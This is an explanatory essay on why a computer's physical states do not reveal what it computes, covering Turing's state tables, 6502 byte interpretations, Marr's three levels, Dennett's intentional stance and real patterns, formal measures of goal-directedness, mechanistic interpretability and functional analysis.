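# Why knowing a computer's physical states does not reveal what it is doing: the intentional stance, functional explanation and reverse engineering

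## Physical states, programs and levels of description

A computer's physical state is its complete low-level condition at a given moment, down to the voltage on every transistor. People usually describe a computer by the task it is doing, such as playing chess or calculating a payroll. Both descriptions concern the same machine, but it is hard to work out the task from the voltages. Someone with a complete record of a machine's physical states over an hour could still be unable to say whether it had been playing chess or calculating wages. Philosophers of mind, neuroscientists, software engineers and neural network researchers have all run into this difficulty and have drawn different lessons from it.

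A record of a computer's physical states allows prediction. For example, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described a toy machine with a wheel that has three resting positions. The wheel turns 120 degrees to the next position every second unless a lever stops it, and a lamp lights in one of the positions. The position is the machine's state, the lever supplies its input and the lamp is its output. Each move from one position to the next is a state transition, and a small table lists them all. With the lever off, position 1 leads to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 back to 1. With the lever on, each position leads to itself. Anyone who knows the table, the present position and the future movements of the lever can predict indefinitely when the lamp will light.

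A digital computer has the same kind of table, but a much larger one. Turing estimated that the computer then running at Manchester had about 2 to the power 165,000 states. Nobody could write that table out, and even if somebody did, it would contain only numbered states and their successors, with no reference to chess.

Engineers don't need the table because they build machines that follow stored instructions. A program is a set of these instructions, and the processor is the part that carries them out. Turing's example is 6809430217, an instruction to add the number in storage position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302. The final 17 specifies the operation. But the same ten digits can also be an ordinary number, a little under seven billion, and the digits alone don't show whether they are an instruction or a number.

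*Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, a 1946 report to the US Army by Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann, proposed storing numbers and instructions in a single memory, provided that the machine could tell them apart. After taking an instruction from place n in the memory, the control unit normally takes the next one from place n + 1, so a string of digits counts as an instruction when the control unit reads it as one. The report also proposed that programs be able to overwrite part of an instruction with a newly computed number. The same string can therefore be data at one moment and an instruction the next.

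### One byte, several readings

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried out the methods of neuroscience on the 6502, the processor of the Apple I. The 6502 handles data in bytes, groups of eight binary digits. Suppose one location in its memory holds the byte 01000001. Physically, this is a row of eight high or low voltages. As a binary number, it is 64 + 1, or 65. In ASCII, the standard code for text, 65 is the capital letter A. In the table of operation codes in masswerk's *6502 Instruction Set*, an online reference for programmers, the same byte is the instruction EOR, short for "exclusive or".

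To carry out the instruction, the processor takes the byte that follows in memory, adds the contents of a register (a small store on the chip) named X, and uses the result to look up a two-byte address. It then fetches the byte at that address and compares it, digit by digit, with the byte in its main register, the accumulator. It writes a 1 where the digits differ and a 0 where they agree. According to C64-Wiki, the instruction takes six ticks of the processor's clock.

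The byte's meaning depends on what the rest of the machine does with it. The 6502 has a program counter, a register that holds the address of the current instruction. If the program counter reaches the byte when an instruction is due, the byte is an EOR instruction. If an addition instruction fetches the byte, it is a number, and its value depends on a single bit elsewhere on the chip, the "decimal flag". With the flag off, the byte is worth 65, and adding 9 gives 01001010, which is 74. With the flag on, the processor treats each half of the byte as a decimal digit, 0100 for 4 and 0001 for 1, so the byte is worth 41, and adding 9 gives 01010000, which stands for 50.

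The letter is harder to find, since no 6502 instruction is specific to letters. A program that turns capitals into small letters can add 32 to the byte, which gives 97, the ASCII code for a small a. The processor performs that addition the same way it would add 32 pence to a bill. The byte is an A because the program later sends it to a printer that draws an A, or matches it against a byte that arrived when somebody pressed the A key.

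A complete record of the chip includes the program counter and the decimal flag, so in one sense it contains most of what the reader needs. But the reader still has to know which of several thousand voltages is the decimal flag. The record also omits the printer and the keyboard, which are not on the chip.

The function a machine computes can depend on conventions outside the machine. Rapaport's *On the Relation of Computing to the World* discusses an example from the philosopher Michael Rescorla, in which a machine takes a row of strokes and doubles it. If n strokes stand for the number n, the machine computes 2n. Some textbooks let n + 1 strokes stand for n, so that a single stroke can stand for zero, and on that convention the same machine computes 2n + 1. With the textbook convention for inputs and the plain one for outputs, it computes 2n + 2. The machine's physical history is identical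 in all three cases. Rapaport distinguishes a "narrow" description, which covers only the machine's operations on symbols, from a "wide" one, which includes what the symbols are about, such as the pieces and board of a chess program or the soldiers and battlefield of a wargame. Whether the wide description belongs to the computation itself is disputed.

### Marr's three levels

Many later writers sort such descriptions by a scheme that the vision scientist David Marr set out in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his 1982 book *Vision*. Neurophysiologists had found cells in the visual system that respond to edges, or even to hands, but Marr came to doubt that these discoveries explained seeing. He observed that finding a hand-detector did not enable anyone to program one. He proposed that fully understanding any information-processing machine requires understanding it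 at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

The top level, which Marr called computational theory, covers what the machine does and why. The cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and a refund cancels a purchase. Marr wrote that these rules define addition, but other operations also satisfy them. For example, taking the cube root of the sum of the cubes of two prices obeys all four rules, yet it would charge about 1.26 for two items at 1 each. For prices in whole pence, adding the rule that a one-penny item raises any bill by a penny leaves only addition. The error does not damage Marr's scheme, but it shows that a list of requirements can seem to specify a single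 function while allowing others.

Below this is the level of representation and algorithm, which describes how the machine does it. The number thirty-seven can be written as 37, XXXVII or 100101, and the choice matters because decimal numerals make powers of ten easy to spot and powers of two hard, while binary numerals do the reverse. The usual algorithm for adding decimal numerals starts with the rightmost digits and carries when a sum exceeds 9. Other algorithms would give the same totals, some faster and some more tolerant of errors.

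The hardware is the lowest level. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying algorithm as the transistors in a cash register. Marr also mentions a noughts-and-crosses machine by W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman that never loses and is made of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set.

Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely, so inferring higher levels from lower ones is risky. Someone who probes an ordinary computer and records its elements one by one will probably not discover what any of them is doing. Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, since understanding feathers requires aerodynamics. His argument is advice about where to start, supported by examples, and does not prove that working upwards must fail.

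The boundaries between levels are less settled than the tidy scheme suggests. Marr's earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, has four levels, including an extra one that ties an algorithm to particular mechanisms. Rapaport finds the top level "murky" because some philosophers take it to be the mathematical function alone, while others take it to be the purpose the function serves. In the cash register, the function is addition and the purpose is charging customers correctly. An investigator with a good record of the circuits might recover the addition, but the purpose involves customers, who are not part of that record.

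### Role and material

Marr's lower levels can change while the top one stays the same. Functionalism, a theory of mind, similarly holds that a mental or computational state is defined by its causal role, whatever its material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a simplified example in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to bring on anxiety, a wish to be rid of it, and wincing. Early versions of the theory specified such roles with rules of the form "in this state, with this input, go into that state and produce that output", the same form as the table for Turing's wheel. As a method, functionalism means explaining a state by its role before turning to its material.

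Multiple realization occurs when physically different systems carry out the same function or program. For example, the EDVAC, built in Pennsylvania, was designed to store numbers in acoustic delay lines, while Burks and colleagues planned to store them as electric charge inside a vacuum tube. Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century Analytical Engine, which was never completed, would have been entirely mechanical. Turing concluded that the use of electricity in both computers and nerves is a superficial similarity.

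Reverse engineering is the attempt to work out an existing system's design or function from its parts and behaviour. This is difficult when a single sequence of physical states can be interpreted in several ways, as the rows of strokes can. Multiple realization, the fact that one program can run on many materials, does not create this difficulty by itself, because each piece of material might still run only one program.

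### Weights and activations

Conventional software begins as text that a person or system wrote for a purpose, but no such text underlies the inner workings of a neural network. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations on lists of numbers, arranged in layers of units. Stanford HAI's *What are Weights?* defines weights as the numbers that set the strength of the connections between units. Activations are the numbers that the units produce in response to a particular input. The weights normally stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input.

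A lecture from the University of Oxford's *Neural Networks* (2025) course uses a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. It takes in 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, passes them through two layers of 16 units, and ends in 10 outputs, one for each digit. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the products, adds a constant called its bias, and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The weights and biases together make 13,002 adjustable numbers, or parameters. Large language models have billions or trillions. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) explains that researchers don't know how to choose good values in advance. They start with random values, have the network predict the next word of a text, and let a separate algorithm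 adjust the parameters after each attempt, trillions of times. So there is no designer who could explain what a particular weight is for.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) presents a hand-built network with four inputs, two layers of four units and one output. Nearly all of its 36 weights are 1, −1 or 0. For the inputs 1, 0, 0, 0, the first layer's activations are 1, 0, 0, 0, the second layer's are 1, 0, 1, 0, and the output is 0.01. For the inputs 1, 0, 0, 1, the first layer's activations are 1, 0, 0, 1, the second layer's are 0, 0, 1, 1, and the output is 0. Although these figures are exact and complete, few people could tell from them what the network computes.

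The network runs a short algorithm. It checks whether the first two inputs match and whether the last two match, then compares the two results and outputs 0 if they are the same. To see this, a reader has to treat the first two units of the first layer as one pair and the other two as a second pair, and consider only whether the units in each pair have equal values. The second layer has no counterpart in the algorithm. The weights have no labels showing how to group the units, and Geiger and colleagues could supply the grouping because they knew the algorithm from the start.

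Researchers who study trained networks have to find both the algorithm and the grouping. They can record and change any value in the network, with computing power as the only real limit. Geiger and colleagues point out that neuroscientists can only imagine having such access to a brain. This access is only the start of an explanation. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to provide the rest, and *Physics Steering* (2025) describes it as reverse engineering neural networks into algorithms that people can understand.

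### Four separate questions

Understanding a machine can mean being able to predict it, say what it computes, say what it believes or wants, or control it. People often treat these abilities as the same, but success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

A perfect prediction can explain very little. A simulator that computes a 6502 processor's voltages step by step will predict every move of a chess program running on it, even though the simulator contains no concept of chess. Similarly, anyone with a copy of a language model's weights can calculate its response to a given text by running the copy. People can also predict a chess program's moves without a record of its physical states, as when an opponent expects it to save its queen. Dennett's argument for predicting behavior from beliefs and goals rests on this habit.

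Knowing what a machine computes lets us make different predictions from knowing its physical states. A shopper who knows that a cash register adds prices can predict the total without knowing any of the register's voltages, but can't predict from this what the register will do when its power supply starts to fail.

Ascribing beliefs or wants to a machine involves a further standard. In a 1976 draft of *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy considered this legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. A correct account of a machine's algorithm does not automatically meet that condition. For example, we can correctly describe the cash register's algorithm, but hardly anyone would say that the register wants the bill to be right.

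Control is easy to mistake for understanding. Someone holding the lever can stop Turing's wheel without knowing how many positions it has. Similarly, researchers can use activation steering to make a language model's answers more polite, for example, by adding a chosen list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations as it runs. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), if the behaviour shifts as researchers vary the vector's strength, they have shown that they can influence it, but not that the model contains an internal variable for politeness. The vector may mix several concepts, and other vectors might work just as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise treats steering as evidence of causal influence but not, by itself, as an explanation of the mechanism. It also warns that a vector found on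 one task may fail on another.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) describes cases in which researchers can read a variable from a model's activations even though it plays no part in producing the output. They may measure the variable accurately and raise or lower it without changing the model's behavior.

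## Dennett's argument for predicting by beliefs and goals

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett considered how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. He described three methods, which he called stances. Each requires different knowledge and fails in different circumstances.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. For a chess computer, this means tracing the energy of the keystrokes through the circuits until the machine prints its reply. Dennett accepted that this would work in principle, but called it "a pointless and herculean labor" because nobody could keep track of so many variables. People mostly take the physical stance towards a computer when something has obviously gone wrong, such as a flood in the machine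 room. Because the physical stance doesn't assume the machine is working properly, it is the only stance that can predict a breakdown.

In the design stance, we ignore what a machine is made of and assume that every part works as designed. Someone who has the program can work out the computer's reply to any move by following the instructions by hand. The parts can be as large as a routine that tests the consequences of a move or as small as a transistor. Typists took the same stance when they expected a bell to ring near the end of a line. These predictions take much less work than physical ones, but they fail when a part breaks, since a melted transistor still obeys the laws of physics but no longer does what the wiring diagram shows.

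By 1971, according to Dennett, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. An opponent could still look for the best move and expect the computer to make it. This is the intentional stance, which ascribes goals and information to the computer and assumes that it will act rationally on them. The goals include checkmate and winning pieces. The information includes the position of the pieces and perhaps the opponent's weakness for trading knights for bishops.

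The intentional stance requires no knowledge of the program or the circuits, but it assumes that the design is good as well as that the machine works as designed. If a programming mistake makes the computer give away its queen in some rare position, an opponent who expects rational play won't predict it. The prediction can also fail because the opponent is wrong about the computer's information, because several moves are equally good, or because the opponent is too weak a player to find the best one. The last problem is serious with a strong program, since anyone who could always find its move by this method would play as well as it does. But a rough prediction can still be useful. Dennett later pointed out that a typical position allows many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit.

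Dennett considered the choice of stance a practical matter. The same person can take the intentional stance as the computer's opponent, the design stance when improving its program and the physical stance when repairing it. He thought doubts about whether the computer really has beliefs were misplaced, because we make the same predictions whether we call its contents beliefs or information. He also denied that the word "information" assumes less about the computer. A man who owns an encyclopedia in a language he can't read has the information in it only in a weak sense, and a computer that uses information to choose moves must have it in a stronger sense.

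### Prediction without explanation

A successful prediction from the intentional stance reveals very little about the machinery. Dennett was willing to bet that more than nine hundred out of a thousand American mathematicians would answer thirty-five if he asked them for seven times five. He would have made the same bet about any Martians he could talk to, so winning it would not support any particular theory of how brains multiply.

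Dennett also thought that psychology could not stop at this kind of prediction, because such predictions take intelligence for granted. A theorist who calls a brain event a "signal" or a "command" takes out what Dennett called a loan of intelligence, since something must be clever enough to read the signal or obey the command. To repay the loan, the theorist must describe unintelligent mechanisms that do the reading or obeying. An investigator can use the intentional stance to work out what the machinery has to achieve, but needs the design stance to explain how it does so.

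The behaviourist B. F. Skinner wanted to predict an animal's behaviour from stimuli, without mentioning beliefs or desires. In reply, Dennett imagined a mouse trained to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose for food. If someone moves the bar an inch further away, a law connecting stimuli to bodily movements implies that the mouse will take four steps and poke its nose into empty air. We expect a fifth step because we assume that the mouse wants the food and can see the bar. Dennett concluded that Skinner's experiments had relied on such assumptions all along, using boxes that left the animal only one sensible movement to make.

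### Does the stance apply to everything?

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) defines a believer as any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively using the intentional stance. Someone using the stance ascribes to the system the beliefs it ought to have, given its experience and interests, and the desires it ought to have, such as those for survival and comfort. Ascribing a false belief requires a special explanation, for example that a trustworthy friend made a mistake.

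Dennett raised the objection that this definition seems to apply to everything, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. If it is rational, it will stay put, which is what it does. Dennett replied that this story doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict already. We knew the lectern would do nothing, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

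A thermostat is a harder case because the intentional stance works on it. If we say that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, we can correctly predict that the boiler will come on. Dennett accepted this, but added that the thermostat's "beliefs" have hardly any content. The same mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to them, so nothing inside it is specifically about heat.

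Dennett then imagined giving the thermostat more abilities. It could recognize shivering people by sight, use its knowledge of geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and learn to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition makes the device less suited to controlling anything other than the temperature of a room, and leaves fewer plausible interpretations of its internal states. Eventually only one interpretation is left in practice, although others always remain possible in principle. The simple thermostat has many plausible interpretations, as does the machine that doubles rows of strokes, which computes different functions under different conventions. Dennett thought that the difference between the thermostat and a person is very large but only one of degree, with no sharp boundary between them.

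### What the Martian misses

Engineers can understand a thermostat without mentioning its beliefs. A sufficiently good physicist might understand people the same way, and then our beliefs would exist only for observers who can't do the physics. The philosopher Robert Nozick put this objection to Dennett by imagining Martians who can predict everything humans do from the movements of particles.

Dennett replied that such Martians would still miss something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and they correctly predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. The broker could have placed the order using countless other movements and words, and the market would have responded in the same way. If the Martians don't see that these physically different events are all ways of placing the same order, they have missed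 a real pattern.

Dennett made the point again with a prediction contest between a human and the Martian. A woman answers the telephone, and from her side of the call the human learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner and will buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to calculate the car's whole journey, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles from the house, and he can't understand how the human got the right answer from so little information.

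Dennett admitted that the story has a flaw. A Martian who enters a contest must think that his opponent wants to win, so he is already taking the intentional stance. The argument has another gap. With unlimited computing power, the Martian could calculate the effects of every possible telephone call and find that a vast number of them lead to the same trade. He would then have the regularity as a long list, while the human can state it in one sentence. They would differ only in the length of their descriptions, which became Dennett's test for real patterns ten years later.

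### Useful fictions and short descriptions

The philosopher Stephen Stich objected in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s reprinted in his 2011 collected papers, that Dennett had turned beliefs into convenient fictions. Stich quoted Dennett's phrase "idealized fictions" and Dennett's example of a woman named Mary and two robots. One robot, Ruth, has internal processes that closely match Mary's. The other, Sally, produces the same outputs as Ruth with a quite different program. All three are alike from the intentional stance, so ascribing a belief to any of them implies almost nothing about its internal workings. Objections based on lookup tables, machines that merely retrieve stored answers, also rely on this weak link between belief and internal workings.

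In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody can find an object's centre of gravity by cutting it open, but physicists have good reason to use the idea. Dennett's "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he had ever lost, is just as well defined but has no use. To distinguish useful abstractions from useless ones, he borrowed a test from the mathematics of randomness. A pattern counts as real if it allows a shorter description of the data than the bit map, which lists every element one by one. The pattern is real even if nobody can find that shorter description.

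Dennett's example was a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars. A bit map of the picture takes 900 bits, one for each dot. A short rule can describe the whole picture if there is no noise, but otherwise the description also has to identify the dots that break the rule.

Suppose that the rule takes 50 bits and that another 10 bits give the number of exceptions. The simplest way to identify the exceptions is to list their positions, at 10 bits each. A better way is for the sender and receiver to number every possible set of that many dots in advance, so that the sender only has to transmit the number of the right set. The approximate totals are:

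| Dots that break the rule | Listing each position | Numbering the sets | Bit map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (1%) | 150 bits | 130 bits | 900 bits |
| 90 (10%) | 960 bits | 478 bits | 900 bits |
| 225 (25%) | 2,310 bits | 786 bits | 900 bits |
| 450 (50%) | 4,560 bits | 955 bits | 900 bits |

With 25% noise, someone who knew only the first method would conclude that there was no pattern, but the second method would show that there was one. With 50% noise, neither method gives a shorter description than the bit map. Dennett included such a picture, made by the same program as the others, and was reluctant to say that it contained an "indiscernible" pattern. On his test, how someone produced the data doesn't settle whether it has a pattern.

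Ordinary compression software shows the same gradual loss. Geometry Matters reproduces a demonstration by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, who compressed six versions of a checkerboard image, each noisier than the last. Every version was 65 kilobytes before compression, and the compressed files were 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes.

These figures assume that the receiver wants an exact copy. Often people only want to know that the picture shows bars with 25% noise, and describing that takes very few bits. As The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points out, randomness is easy to compress if we only want to reproduce its statistics, since we can model a coin toss by tossing a coin. Our predictions about people usually leave out detail in the same way, as when we expect a friend to be late for dinner without trying to predict the minute.

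Stich's objection also raises the question of whether a pattern in behaviour needs a matching pattern inside the head. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought so, and expected to find beliefs written in the brain in a language of thought. Dennett thought this might turn out to be true, but that the success of the intentional stance did not establish it. To show that a pattern can appear without a matching one in the process that produces it, he made the black bars in another way. He scattered dots around five centres, then repeatedly chose a small vertical window at random and gave all its dots the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars appeared, although no step contained the rule about ten black dots and ten white ones.

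### A glider and a galaxy

Dennett used the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, as a case where the physics is completely known. The game runs on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. At every tick, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, turns on or stays on if exactly three are, and otherwise turns off or stays off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole future of the grid without error.

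Five cells in the right arrangement form a glider. Here are its first four ticks, with # for a cell that is on:

```
 start    tick 1   tick 2   tick 3   tick 4
 . # . .  . . . .  . . . .  . . . .  . . . .
 . . # .  # . # .  . . # .  . # . .  . . # .
 # # # .  . # # .  # . # .  . . # #  . . . #
 . . . .  . # . .  . # # .  . # # .  . # # #
```

After four ticks the original shape is back, one cell further down and one further to the right. No cell has moved, since cells only switch on and off, and the rule has no term for gliders. But someone who has noticed the glider can predict where it will be after 400 ticks by dividing by four, while someone who works cell by cell has to apply the rule 400 times. Unlike the rule, the shortcut can fail, because the glider can be destroyed by stray cells in its path.

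Mathematicians have proved that a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, could in principle be built on the Life grid from gliders and similar objects. Dennett cites an estimate that a version that can also copy itself would need about ten trillion cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the display would be three kilometres across, and the machine would look like a hazy galaxy from far enough away to see all of it.

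Dennett imagined this machine playing chess against itself. Someone who knew the state of every cell could predict the next move by updating trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, without noticing that the machine was playing a game. Someone who knew how the cells represent chess moves could instead work out White's best move and predict that the machine would play it. This prediction might be wrong, since the program might play badly or debris might break the machine, but a person could make it in their head.

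### The two black boxes

The chess player in Life shows how much work the intentional stance can save. *Two Black Boxes* (1992), a fable Dennett wrote in response to a talk by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, describes a regularity that investigators can't even state without taking that stance.

Dennett imagines scientists studying two boxes connected by a copper wire. Pressing button *a* on the first box makes a red light flash on the second, and pressing button *b* makes a green light flash. Neither button turns on the second box's amber light. The scientists tap the wire and find that each press sends a different string of 10,000 bits. The second box contains an ordinary computer with a huge program and a huge database. They can trace any string through this computer, step by step, and explain why it turned on a particular light. But they can't say what the strings that turn on the red light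 have in common, and they can't predict which light a new string will turn on without running it through the box or simulating the process by hand. When they alter a string themselves, the amber light nearly always flashes.

The builders, Al and Bo, then arrive and explain their machines. Each has spent years filling a computer with facts about the world. Pressing button *a* makes Al's computer send an English sentence, in ASCII, that is true according to its database. Pressing button *b* makes it send a false one. Bo's computer checks the sentence against its own database and flashes red for true, green for false and amber for anything that isn't a well-formed English sentence. Anyone who has heard this explanation can write a string that produces a red flash, such as "Whales don't fly", or a green one, such as "New York is the capital of Spain".

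The scientists had already opened both computers and could explain every flash. They did not know that the strings were sentences, a fact that depends on the English language and on whales, which are outside the boxes. Scientists in a real laboratory would probably have tried reading the strings as ASCII early on, but only because they would have known that people use it to send text.

In Dennett's fable, philosophers object that "true" is not quite the right word, because the databases contain some errors. He allows them a more careful version, that red strings are fairly short English sentences that the second box "believes". Others object that truth can't cause the red light to flash, since the physical steps already explain each flash completely. Dennett answers that nobody would have had this doubt if the wire had carried a high voltage for one button and a low voltage for the other,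 and that the connection between button and light is just as reliable in the actual case.

Dennett conceded that some purely formal description of the red strings must exist. Bo's program amounts to one, since it sorts the strings without outside help. But the program is enormous, and it didn't help the scientists write a new red string. The fable shows that complete access to two computers can leave a simple regularity between them unexplained. Because Dennett invented it to make this point, it can't show how often real machines are like the boxes.

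### Two good interpretations of one person

Dennett's test allows more than one real pattern in the same data. Suppose Brown and Jones each have an account of what Ella believes and wants. The accounts agree on most things but sometimes lead to different predictions. When they do, each man is sometimes right, and neither can improve his account by studying his mistakes. Both predict much better than chance and attribute their failures to noise. Dennett held that there may be no further fact about which of them has described Ella's real beliefs.

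Dennett had made a similar claim about machines. Two people might agree about everything a device will do and still take it to be running different programs, because they disagree about which of its actions are errors. Dennett held that there is no answer to which program it is really running. His reply to Stich therefore requires a major concession. Beliefs are real in the sense that the patterns are there, but two incompatible sets of beliefs can both be real in that sense.

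Millhouse (2021) proposed a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret the physical system faithfully as having a pattern rather than on how much the pattern compresses the data. If the pattern really is there, a short program should be able to interpret the system that way. The test would count against a reading of the lectern, or of Ella, that needed a long list of special cases.

### Formal tests of when the stance pays

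Dennett described the success of the intentional stance as an objective fact, but gave no way to calculate it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) supplied one. It left out the design stance and compared two kinds of description. A "device" description specifies directly how the system responds to each input. An "agent" description specifies a goal, and the responses follow from working out how best to achieve it. An observer starts with even odds, watches the system, calculates how probable its behaviour would be under each kind of description, and updates the odds by Bayes' rule.

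Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle could be described as an agent with one of the balloons as its goal, or as a device responding only to its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion sets of responses. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured an agent by about 940 to one. The odds also favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, which Orseau and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of reaching that balloon at all.

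The result depends on what the observer assumes an agent can do. In one trial the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another. The agent description was much more probable if agents could change their goals, but the device description was more probable if they had to keep the same goal throughout. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call their result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

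Their mathematics also has a counterpart to Nozick's Martian. For an observer with unlimited computing power, a device description can include a general procedure for working out an agent's best action. Adding this procedure lengthens the description by a fixed amount, so the evidence for an agent can never exceed a fixed limit, however long the observer watches. The intentional stance has a growing advantage only for observers with limited computing power. Orseau and colleagues suggest weakening the effect of this procedure by giving less weight to descriptions that take a long time to compute. *Agents and Devices* contains only small grid experiments, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes before trying a related method in more complex settings.

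In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues measure how strongly a system pursues a given goal. They imagine agents that pursue the goal with different levels of skill but otherwise act as randomly as possible. They find the agent that best predicts the system's actual behaviour, then calculate how much better it predicts that behaviour than random guessing does.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting agent does the same, and the average natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. The figure for blind guessing is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options,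 and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

This measure gives Dennett's lectern a score of 0 if staying put is its only option, as he would want. But if someone lists "move" as a second option and takes staying at the centre of the world as the goal, the lectern always makes the best choice and scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. This happens because the measure compares the goal with blind guessing, and almost any account of a lectern is better than that. Dennett's own reply compared the goal with what we already knew, that lecterns stay where they are. The method of Orseau and colleagues is closer to his because it compares the goal with a simple mechanical description.

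Other researchers have tried to define agents by their internal states. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), an interpretation assigns a belief to each internal state of a system. It is consistent if each input moves the system to a state whose belief is the one Bayes' rule would produce from the old belief and the input. To count as an agent, the system must also have goals and act rationally. This is a stricter test than predicting behaviour from outside, but perhaps not by much, since *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) reports that the conditions for a consistent interpretation are relatively weak. Its sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), says that a given system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and questions whether agents can be told apart from non-agents even in principle.

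*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, concluding that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from a system's behaviour or from its internal mechanisms. It recommends instead studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations. Dennett could have agreed with part of this, since he thought that people choose a stance for practical reasons and that two interpretations can be equally good, but he would have insisted that whether a particular interpretation succeeds is a matter of fact. The mouse's score of 0.19 supports both sides. The mouse's behaviour doesn't determine which goal, options and standard of comparison to use, but once someone has chosen them, the score follows by arithmetic.

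## Functional explanation and whether the inside matters

### Breaking a capacity into simpler ones

Dennett thought that psychologists must eventually explain intelligence by unintelligent mechanisms. The usual method is functional analysis, which explains what a system can do by what its parts can do and how they fit together. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, distinguishes this method from functionalism as a theory of what mental states are. A psychologist can use the method without accepting the theory.

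Cummins, in *Functional analysis* (1975), describes two ways to explain a capacity. Sometimes a general law is enough. A cork released under water rises because water pushes up on any submerged object with a force equal to the weight of the water it displaces, and a cork weighs less than that. No such law covers an assembly line's capacity to make its product, so we explain it by listing the simpler things that the workers and machines can do and the order in which they do them. Ideally, the analysis continues until general laws can explain the simplest capacities.

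According to Cummins, a part has a function only relative to an analysis of some larger system. The heart pumps and also makes noise, but its function is to pump because pumping helps explain how the circulatory system carries food and oxygen. An analysis of the system's capacity to make a throbbing noise would explain very little, even if every statement in it were true, because it would only add small noises together to make a larger one. An analysis explains more when the parts' capacities are much simpler than the whole's and different in kind, since the way the parts are organized then has to account for the difference.

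Psychologists sometimes imagine the parts as homunculi, little people in the head. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block describes replacing one intelligent homunculus with a team of stupider ones, then replacing each of them with a still stupider team, until the remaining jobs are purely mechanical. For example, a system that recognizes words might have one part that fetches a word, another that compares it with a list, and a third that retrieves the matching dictionary entry.

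### Multiplication, taken apart

Block's main example is a program that multiplies by repeated addition. To multiply 13 by 11, it puts 13 in a register M, 11 in a register N and 0 in a register A. If N is not 0, the program subtracts 1 from N, adds M to A, and checks N again. After eleven rounds N is 0 and A holds 143.

A faster program uses shifts. Moving every digit of a binary number one place to the left doubles it, and moving them one place to the right halves it, ignoring any remainder. In each round this program adds M to A if N ends in 1, then shifts M left and N right:

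| Round | N at the start | M at the start | A at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1011 (11) | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 101 (5) | 26 | 39 |
| 3 | 10 (2) | 52 | 39 |
| 4 | 1 (1) | 104 | 143 |

Both programs rely on addition, which we can break down further. To add two binary digits, Block uses two gates, each of which takes two inputs and gives one output. An EXCLUSIVE-OR gate outputs 1 only if its inputs differ, which gives the digit to write down. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, which gives the digit to carry. For 1 + 1, the digit to write down is 0 and the digit to carry is 1, giving 10, which is two in binary. Longer numbers need extra gates to add in the carry from the column to the right.

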